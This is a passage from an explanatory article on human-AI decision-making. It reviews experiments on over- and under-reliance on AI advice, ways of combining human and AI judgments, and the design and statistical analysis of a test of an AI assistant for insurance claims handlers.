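The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the AI's prediction would be if the condition were present divided by how likely it would be if the condition were absent. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence ($b = 1$) and their own opinion ($d = 1$). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight ($b$ of about 0.26) and their own opinion nearly full weight ($d$ of about 0.88).

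Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' estimates worse, because someone who moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough still improves it. The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, the AI's estimate looks like evidence for the condition, multiplying the odds by about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, with a weight of 0.26, raises their estimate from 50% to about 59%. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the same shadow into account. Perhaps only 40% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition,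 in which case the radiologist should have lowered theirs.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 52%, the radiologist would adjust in the right direction but could go too far, and the average error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25%, there was no risk of overshooting, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by frequency, the three changes nearly cancel out.

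The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, but it fits the data much better than the alternatives they tried. The specialists' pooled opinion is also an imperfect guide to what the patients had, though the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

People can also under-rely on AI because they overrate their own evidence. In an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring describes a similar experiment with fact-checkers, who sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. The fact-checkers mostly overrated their own evidence, whereas the radiologists had judged theirs about right and undervalued the AI's. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but fact-checkers also need to learn how often they are wrong themselves.

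### People who accepted faulty answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the opposite problem. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

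In the first study, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it.

A later study of 450 people offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, and they accepted slightly more of the right advice.

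| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 46% | 71% | 32% | 51% |
| Later study, no rewards or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Later study, rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% |

In the first two rows, people solved more puzzles on average with the chatbot than without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. When given rewards and feedback, they solved about as many with the chatbot as without it. They used its advice better, but they had also become much better at solving the puzzles alone, so a chatbot that was right about half the time couldn't help them much.

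The 80% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. About 54% of the people without it also got these puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. If the people who consulted it were similar, its bad advice misled roughly another 26%. The design is a severe test because the chatbot made the mistakes people are already prone to make.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They count it whenever someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer. The advice clearly changed people's answers, but the data can't distinguish people who accepted it without thinking from people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

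It is hard to say why the radiologists trusted the AI too little and the puzzle-solvers trusted it too much, because the two experiments differ in many ways. The radiologists were experts who saw a probability with no explanation, whether they wanted it or not. The puzzle-solvers were students and online workers who chose to ask for help, perhaps because they were stuck, and got a fluent explanation.

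The same people can both miss correct AI suggestions and be misled by wrong ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone, but they still missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time.

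Teams missed corrections far more often (64.5%) when one of the two AI systems agreed with their wrong answer. An AI's agreement can therefore do harm even when it changes nobody's mind. The question writers deliberately looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so teamwork probably helped more than it would on ordinary trivia.

### When different errors permit a gain

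Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much a person and an AI could achieve if someone combined their judgments perfectly. In their model, the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible answer. The right answer tends to score higher, but both sets of scores contain random error. The possible gain depends on how accurate each is and on the correlation between their scores, $\rho$.

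With two possible answers, the calculation is short. First convert each accuracy to a strength, $z$, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 70% gives a $z$ of 0.52, and 75% gives 0.67. The strength of the combination is then

$$z_T = \sqrt{\frac{z_H^2 + z_{AI}^2 - 2\rho\, z_H z_{AI}}{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

If the scores are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and $z_T$ is $\sqrt{0.27 + 0.45}$, or about 0.85, which converts back to an accuracy of 80%. Here are the results for a person who is right 70% of the time alone:

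| Correlation | With an AI that is right 75% of the time | With an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.2 | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.7% | 90.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, there is still a gain with the weaker AI but not with the stronger one, because the gain falls to zero when the correlation equals $z_H / z_{AI}$. Above that value, the best weight for the person's evidence is negative.

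Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs that both people and image classifiers had labelled. The correlation between a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A person and a classifier often did better together than two people or two classifiers, though not when the classifier was very weak.

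That is a stricter test than synergy, since the combination has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. It's useful because a second AI is often cheaper than a person. In the example above, adding the person to the 75% AI raises accuracy to 76.7% at a correlation of 0.4. By the same formula, adding a second 75% AI instead, with a correlation of 0.7, gives 76.8%.

The model describes how well a statistical rule can combine both parties' answers and confidence ratings. A person who sees the AI's advice has to mentally weigh it against their own judgment, and the radiologists' results show how far short this can fall.

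Confidence matters because it shows which party to follow on a given case. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. A well-calibrated AI is right 75% of the time when it reports 75% confidence. An AI with good metacognitive sensitivity is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An AI that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide when to overrule it.

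Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. The first AI is right 75% of the time and always equally confident, so the best policy is to follow it every time and score 75%. The second AI is right only 70% of the time. On half of the cases it is confident and right 95% of the time, and on the other half it is unsure and right 45% of the time. Someone who follows it when it is confident, and otherwise relies on the person, scores

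$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 82.5\%.$$

A less accurate AI can be the better partner, as Li and Steyvers confirmed by pairing people's and classifiers' answers to the same distorted photographs. But good sensitivity is not guaranteed when people and the AI disagree, which is when it matters most. In the trivia matches, choosing whichever answer the AI's confidence favoured worked little better than chance in those cases.

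### Independent judgments and a tiebreaker

If people are bad at judging AI advice, one remedy is to have them answer without seeing it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

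The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets by combining answers that people had given without help, rather than by running it live. The datasets covered subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The gain was largest, at 8 points, when the first person was among the least accurate.

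Their figures for disagreements show where the gain comes from:

| | Share of all cases | Right answer after seeing AI advice | Right answer from tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Tiebreakers, who had no first answer to defend, often made the same mistake as the AI, but they did better overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. Correctly resolved disagreements work out to about 17.5% of all cases with advice and about 21% with a tiebreaker.

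Following the AI in every disagreement would also give 21%. So on these rounded averages, the tiebreaker recovers what people lose by mishandling advice but does not beat the AI alone. Results vary between datasets. Berger and colleagues report that the procedure raised accuracy further where people with advice already beat the AI.

A vote of this kind can beat the AI only if the people are good enough. If everyone's errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the condition is

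$$\left(\frac{p_H}{1 - p_H}\right)^2 > \frac{p_{AI}}{1 - p_{AI}},$$

where $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ are the accuracies of a person and the AI. Two people who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time. Shared errors would lower that limit.

The procedure also needs more labour, because 22% to 49% of cases went to a second person, depending on the dataset. The procedure did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance. A hospital could reduce labour costs by having junior doctors answer first and senior doctors settle the disagreements, since a more accurate tiebreaker raises the score considerably.

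### Dividing cases between people and AI

Another option is routing, which sends each case to whichever party seems more likely to be right. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for their radiologists. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything alone. If it costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction, because the radiologists in the study misused the predictions. A perfect reasoner would do better with them, so training could change the best division.

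Routing has produced little in practice. In Xu and colleagues' study, it added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own score.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) followed up on that study in October with *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They adapted the earlier study's two kinds of assistance, tried many more ways of routing, and moved to tasks that matter for supervising AI systems, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The majority answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. Choosing the right answer whenever either the majority or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%.

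The routing methods achieved almost none of that gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups and, for each one, kept whichever routing rule did best on the test questions. Although this selection favored the routing methods, their average result was 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI.

The first kind of assistance showed people the model's three most likely answers, in random order and with a reason for each. The second broke a question into parts and left people to fill in the parts where the model's confidence was low. Both were meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

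| | Unassisted | With three likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse on the questions the model got wrong. By these figures, a perfect router's score falls from 78% to about 72%, so this assistance removed much of the difference between people and AI that routing depends on. Breaking questions into parts raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but similarly lowered people's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. On one test, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

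Shi and colleagues describe the differences between assisted and unassisted people as observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. They also tested each kind of assistance with a different model, which makes the kinds harder to compare. But Xu and colleagues had found something similar. People with help improved mainly by adopting the model's correct answers and seldom by catching its mistakes.

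Moehring suggests in Krass's interview that developers could train AI systems to focus on information people are not already using. In the Bayesian model, this would lower the correlation, which is roughly what Hemmer and colleagues achieved with their complementary image classifier.

### Learning when the AI is wrong

In most experiments, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had a single session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were given the right answer after each task.

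| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn the outcome can't find out which explanations to distrust. But the ranges with feedback all include zero, the last row has only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback.

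Shaw and Nave assigned feedback at random, but always together with rewards. Their participants became better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also improved without the chatbot, so the combination gained no advantage over people working alone. An experiment on feedback therefore also has to measure how much the feedback improves unaided performance.

Practice seems to help in longer tasks. The trivia teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that recorded every answer and found that people learned to follow a better AI over time, but only if the task contained clues about when the AI was right.

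### Where people and AI beat both baselines

The inventory game that Baek and colleagues ran is one of the clearer successes. Each participant played three rounds, with a different kind of help in each. The table compares their average scores with those of the formula and the model alone:

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Inventory formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
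| Language model that sees the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the model's suggestion and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

When people made the final decision and could change particular orders, they improved on the model's score by 0.052. When the model made the decisions and people only gave it general guidance every four periods, the score was slightly lower than the model's own.

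Several features of the game may have helped. The players saw the model's reasoning, so they could check it against what had happened. Each period, they learned how much customers had bought and which orders had arrived. An attentive person could also easily spot the lost orders that the model sometimes missed. The radiologists had none of these advantages. They saw only a probability and never learned the outcome.

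Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% of people beat both baselines for the blazer, and at least 60% did for another product. The participants were students playing a game with three products, so the results show that synergy is possible in this kind of task but give little idea of how large it would be in a real warehouse.

### A design problem or a shrinking opportunity

Berger and colleagues think that researchers have been too pessimistic because they have mostly studied people under conditions that prevent learning. On this view, synergy is mainly a design problem, and better feedback and explanations would produce more of it. The opposing view is that the opportunity for synergy is disappearing. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when the AI is more accurate than people, they can improve simply by always following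 it. It is then unclear why a person should take part, unless there are ethical or legal reasons to involve one.

When a combination scores below the AI alone, the design of the collaboration is a good explanation. People could have matched the AI by copying its answers, so any shortfall comes from how they used its advice or how the work was organized. The tiebreaker results suggest that changing the procedure can remove much of this loss.

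Designing a combination that outperforms a strong AI is harder, because the person has to contribute something the AI lacks, and a better AI leaves less to contribute. In the Bayesian example with a correlation of 0.2, a perfect combination gains 3.3 percentage points over an AI that is right 75% of the time, 0.5 points over one that is right 90% of the time, and practically nothing over one that is right 99% of the time. Similarly, Shi and colleagues rejected some candidate tests for the October study because the models were already close to perfect.

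People can keep contributing for longer as AI improves if their information is separate from the AI's. With a correlation of zero, a person who is right 70% of the time could remove about 21% of the errors of an AI that is right 75% of the time, and about 15% of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. The clinical histories in the radiology study are an example of separate information. Privacy rules and the work of removing personal details have made it hard to train AI on them, but these obstacles may not last. The lost orders in the inventory game give people an even less secure advantage, because a better model would probably notice them.

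Even if people keep an advantage over AI, using it costs more per error avoided as the AI becomes more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues paid about $10 for a radiologist to read one patient's X-ray. At that price, if the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and the combination is perfect, each error avoided costs about $190 with the 75% AI and about $7,000 with the 99% AI. A hospital might pay $7,000 to avoid missing a cancer, but few shops would pay that much to correct an order for blazers.

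## How to design a sound test

Suppose a travel insurer wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its claims handlers. For each claim, a handler can pay in full, pay part, refuse, or ask for more evidence. The insurer plans to have 12 handlers decide 40 past claims, half of them alone and half with the assistant. Anyone testing an AI system this way faces much the same design choices.

### Fixing the answers and the scoring

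The insurer needs to determine the right decision for every claim before any handler sees it. Two senior assessors could independently decide each claim using the policy wording, with a third resolving disagreements and removing claims that the wording doesn't settle. If the insurer determined the right decisions after seeing the results, it might lean towards those the assistant tends to give.

Researchers should write down in advance which comparison matters most, how many people they will test and whose results they will leave out. Before running ChatBench, Chang and colleagues publicly registered their main analyses and rules such as dropping anyone who failed an attention check.

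A computer can mark a choice between four options, but if the handlers were writing letters to customers instead, people would have to grade them. A grader who expects AI to help may be generous to letters written with it. The insurer would need to mix the letters from both conditions, remove anything that shows whether AI was used, and have two people grade each letter separately.

### Setting up the three conditions

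The insurer has to test the handlers alone, the assistant alone, and the two together. Handlers working alone should keep the tools they would have if the insurer never bought the assistant, such as the policy database and a search engine, and the insurer should list these tools with the results. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) likewise let their control group study a technical subject with traditional resources, while others used a language model.

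People in the control group may also use AI secretly. Chang and colleagues repeatedly made workers promise not to use outside tools, but worried that paying for correct answers would tempt them to cheat. They therefore ran one pilot with this payment and one without it. The payment raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points, about what a little extra effort might produce.

The assistant should work on the same claims, with the documents and tools it has when a handler uses it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access and 46 without. Each agent attempted the set only once per condition, so part of the difference could be chance. The insurer can cheaply reduce this kind of uncertainty in its own test by running its assistant 20 times on every claim.

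The insurer should record the exact model version, because companies often change the model behind a product name. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists gpt-4o-2024-05-13. The insurer should also record the assistant's instructions and its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, and keep both the same when testing the assistant alone.

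Saving the conversations helps explain the scores by showing whether people who answered wrongly had rejected good advice or never received it. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a different question or left out something important.

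### Assigning the claims and repeating some of them

The insurer splits the 40 claims at random into two sets of 20. Six handlers, chosen at random, decide the first set alone and the second with the assistant, and the other six do the reverse. Each claim therefore gets six decisions in each condition, and no handler has seen a claim before deciding it.

The insurer also randomizes whether each handler starts with or without the assistant. This balances the effects of practice and tiredness, but using the assistant might still change how someone later works alone. To check for this, the insurer can compare the two conditions in the first session only, when nobody working alone has used the assistant yet, although this between-subjects comparison is less precise.

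Two weeks after each session, every handler decides five of the same claims again under the same condition, without having learned the right answers. The insurer uses these repeats to measure consistency and leaves them out of the accuracy scores.

### Working through the results

Here are the numbers of correct decisions out of 20, with the handlers in order of their unaided scores:

| Handler | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
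|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| With assistant | 14 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Change | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The handlers made 132 correct decisions out of 240 (55%) when working alone and 168 out of 240 (70%) with the assistant, a gain of 15 percentage points. The assistant by itself was right in 624 of 800 attempts (78%).

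If the insurer treated all 480 human decisions as independent, the 95% margin of error on the gain would be about 9 points. But each handler makes many of these decisions, and some handlers benefit from the assistant much more than others. A simple way to allow for this is to calculate one change per handler and see how much the changes vary. Their average is 3 decisions and their standard deviation is 4.1, so the standard error is

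$$\frac{4.1}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 1.19 \text{ decisions}.$$

With only 12 people, the margin of error is about 2.2 standard errors instead of the usual 2, which is 2.6 decisions out of 20, or 13 percentage points. Applying the same method to the handlers' scores with the assistant gives the margin for comparing them with the assistant working alone.

| The combination compared with | Gap | 95% range |
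|---|---|---|
| Handlers alone | +15 points | 2 to 28 |
| Assistant alone | −8 points | −15 to −1 |

The handlers did better with the assistant than without it, but worse than the assistant did alone, which is augmentation without synergy. The size of the gain is very uncertain, and the insurer would need about 70 handlers to bring the margin of error down to 5 points. Giving the same 12 people more claims would help less, because real differences between them would remain.

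These ranges apply only to the 40 claims in the test. Next year's claims might suit the assistant better or worse, so an insurer that wants to predict the assistant's performance on them also has to allow for chance in which claims it picked for the test.

To measure consistency between people, the insurer compares every pair of handlers who decided the same claim in the same condition. Six people make 15 pairs, so 40 claims give 600 pairs:

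| Pair of decisions | Alone | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 204 | 312 |
| One right, one wrong | 252 | 216 |
| Both wrong, same decision | 54 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different decisions | 90 | 12 |

Pairs of handlers made the same decision 43% of the time without the assistant (258 of 600 pairs) and 62% with it (372 of 600). Most of the rise comes from both handlers being right. But when both were wrong, they made the same mistake 38% of the time without the assistant and 83% with it, so a second handler checking the first one's work would catch fewer of the remaining errors than the higher accuracy suggests.

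The repeated claims measure how consistently each handler decides. Each condition has 60 repeats. The second decision matched the first in 42 (70%) when handlers worked alone and in 51 (85%) when they used the assistant. This 15-point rise could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 15 points even before allowing for several repeats from each person. The insurer would need more repeats to find out whether the rise is real. It could also check the saved conversations to see whether handlers who changed their decisions had received different advice the second time.

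### Separating people's ability from the difficulty of the questions

The six handlers with the lowest unaided scores gained 28 points on average, while the other six gained only 2. Some of this difference is luck, so it doesn't establish that the assistant mainly helps weaker handlers. A handler with a 55% chance of getting each claim right would often score two answers above or below the expected 11 just by chance. Such luck would account for about half of the variance in the unaided scores. The lowest scorers were therefore partly unlucky, and would probably have scored better on another set of claims even without help. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain about half of the difference in gains.

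Item response models deal with this problem by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance $P$ that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$\text{alone:} \quad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - \beta_j.$$

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives the "sufficiency of sum scores" as one reason for this model's special status. If people answer the same questions, the number each person gets right contains everything the data can show about their ability. The model also puts people who answered different questions on one scale, if the question sets overlap enough to connect them.

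Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use a model of this family to separate a person's ability alone from their ability with AI. A simple equation with the same ingredients is

$$\text{with AI model } m\text{:} \quad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \kappa_i + \alpha_m - \beta_j,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the person's ability to work with AI and $\alpha_m$ is the boost that AI model $m$ gives the average person. Adding 1 to everyone's $\kappa$ and subtracting 1 from every $\alpha$ would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researcher has to fix a starting point, for example by setting the averages of $\theta$ and $\kappa$ to zero.

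Suppose two people both have a $\theta$ of 0.5, and an AI system has an $\alpha$ of 1.5. On a hard question with a $\beta$ of 1, each has a 38% chance of being right alone. With the AI, the first person, whose $\kappa$ is 0.5, has a 73% chance, and the second, whose $\kappa$ is −0.5, has a 50% chance. On an easy question with a $\beta$ of −1, the AI raises the first person's chance from 82% to 95%. The AI helps this person equally on both questions on the model's scale, but their chance of being right rises by 35 percentage points on the hard question and 13 on the easy one.

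Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people. They report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. They call these gains synergy, but the baseline is people working alone, so the gains are augmentation.

The gains of 29 and 23 points are also larger than the raw score gains in ChatBench, a very similar experiment that used the same two AI models. Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* (2025), a glossary entry on the paper, says the paper's tasks covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, as ChatBench's did. Averaged over the five ChatBench subjects, Chang and colleagues' results show gains of about 20 points with GPT-4o and 8 to 12 points with Llama. An item response model can produce a larger number if it describes a typical person on a question of middling difficulty, where a boost raises the score most. It isn't clear that this explains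 the whole difference, so the larger figures aren't reliable predictions of how much average test scores would rise.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. This is part of the evidence that working with AI is a separate ability, because the result would be hard to explain if solo ability ($\theta$) and ability with AI ($\kappa$) were the same. It doesn't prove that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results, since the study didn't randomly assign this skill.

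An item response model also can't make up for having too few answers per person. With only three unaided answers each, and about an even chance of getting each one right, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 1.15, which is larger than the gap between the two people's $\kappa$ in the example. With 20 answers it is about 0.45. Bayesian models handle sparse data by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, which avoids extreme estimates but provides little information about the individual.

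The equations above also assume that a question's difficulty relative to the others is the same with and without AI. This is doubtful, because a long calculation may be easy for an AI system and a simple picture puzzle hard. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.45 between how often the AI alone got a question right and how often people using it did. Adding how often people alone got it right raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63. A researcher can estimate a separate difficulty for each question in each condition, but this requires many more answers to every question.

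Finally, someone with a high $\kappa$ may contribute little and just copy a good AI system, so the researcher also needs the AI's own answers to the same questions. The questions should include some that neither the person nor the AI can usually solve alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, objects that the usual comparisons between people with and without AI leave out such tasks.

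### Whether people know how well they did

Asking the handlers whether the assistant helps is not a reliable substitute for the insurer's test. Fernandes and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own results with AI. They gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam, and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. On average, people got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right.

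Participants who used AI scored about three problems higher than people who had taken the same test without it in an earlier study. Their scores were also similar to one another. More than half scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher, which is what we would expect if many of them copied answers from the same system. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

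Everyone in this study used AI, so the study can't show how much of their overconfidence AI caused. People also overrate themselves without AI. Before starting, participants predicted they would solve 11.6 problems unaided, but the earlier group had solved only about 10.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes the researchers' second study, which had 452 participants. One group used AI and the other didn't, and participants could earn a bonus if their estimate of their score matched their real score. The AI group again scored higher, but it overestimated its results despite the bonus.

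The two studies also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves the most. Dolan reports that it vanished with AI, and that low and high scorers inflated their results by similar amounts. But in the averages that Fernandes and colleagues give for the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring by 1.7. The researchers based their claim that the effect disappeared on a statistical model of the scores and estimates, not on these averages. Simple averages can exaggerate the effect, because someone who scores low through bad luck will seem overconfident, but "similar amounts" is not a literal description of these averages.

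The insurer can measure self-knowledge by asking handlers after each session how many of the 20 claims they think they got right. Suppose they guess an average of 13 alone and 17 with the assistant, when the true averages are 11 and 14. They overestimate their score in both conditions, and they think the assistant helped them get four more claims right when it helped with three. Also asking how confident they are in each decision would show whether they are less sure when they are wrong, which is when they most need to check the assistant's advice.

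How accurately people judge their own ability may also affect how much they gain from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from working with AI?* (2024), reports that AI helped people with low ability most and, among people of equal ability, gave more help to those with accurate beliefs about their ability. The researchers estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it does now.

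### Whether the gain remains without the AI

Handlers who do well with the assistant may not have learned anything. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are the improvements people show while using it, from effects *of* it, which are the changes in their abilities that remain when they stop. A calculator has a large effect *with*, since it lets almost anyone do long division, but we can't tell from that whether years of using one make people better or worse at arithmetic.

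The two effects can go in opposite directions. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with high-school mathematics students. According to Fernandes and colleagues' summary of the trial, students did 48% better with ChatGPT but 17% worse than a control group in exams. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a version with safeguards, which gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. It raised practice scores even more than the ordinary chatbot did, and largely removed the drop in exam scores. The harm therefore seems to have come from how students used the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because they could finish the exercises without thinking them through.

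Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education. The gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the AI had helped people do the task without removing the underlying difference in skill.

The insurer's design can't measure effects of this kind, because all 12 handlers use the assistant at some point. The insurer would need to assign new handlers at random to work with or without the assistant for a few months, and then test both groups on fresh claims without it. The group that works without the assistant is essential because people also learn from ordinary practice, so a before-and-after test could show handlers improving with the assistant even if they would have improved more without it.

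How much a loss of skill matters depends on the job. If the assistant will always be available, the insurer may care mostly about performance with it. But a handler who must catch the assistant's mistakes needs to keep the skill to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled experiments can't yet show how often skills suffer, because the results cover performance with AI, not learning or the retention of skills.

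### When the questions are too easy or too hard

A test can't show much about what people add if the AI already solves nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 in Chandra and colleagues' test, so a human-AI combination could beat it by only one problem. Detecting such small differences also requires many answers. To tell 98% accuracy from 99% with a margin of error of one percentage point, a researcher would need over 1,100 independent answers in each condition.

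The same problems would be far too hard for most people to solve alone. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and they doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. If ordinary physicists had an hour for each problem, they might score close to zero alone and close to 98% with the AI, but they could get nearly all of that gain by pasting in the question. The relative gain would be meaningless or undefined because it divides by a score at or near zero.

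Chang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in their pilots. College mathematics questions were too difficult for most workers, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion, so the researchers included fewer of these questions in the full study.

A small pilot can reveal both problems before the main test. The insurer could try the assistant and a few handlers on some claims, and switch to a harder or easier type of claim if either scores near 100% or 0%. It should not keep only the claims that the assistant got wrong. Some of those errors would be bad luck, so the assistant would do better on a second attempt, and testing it only on those claims would make it look weaker than it is in ordinary work.

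Sometimes it is better to test a different part of the job. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to choose interesting problems, and to switch to a simpler related problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on experience and conversations, not measurements. A test of these skills might leave more room for people to contribute than another set of calculations, but it would be harder to score because experts disagree about which problems are interesting.

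### When the answer key is wrong

Even experts make mistakes when they write the answers. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. After consulting the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. A later check also found two questions that had more than one reasonable answer because they did not fully specify which conventions to use.

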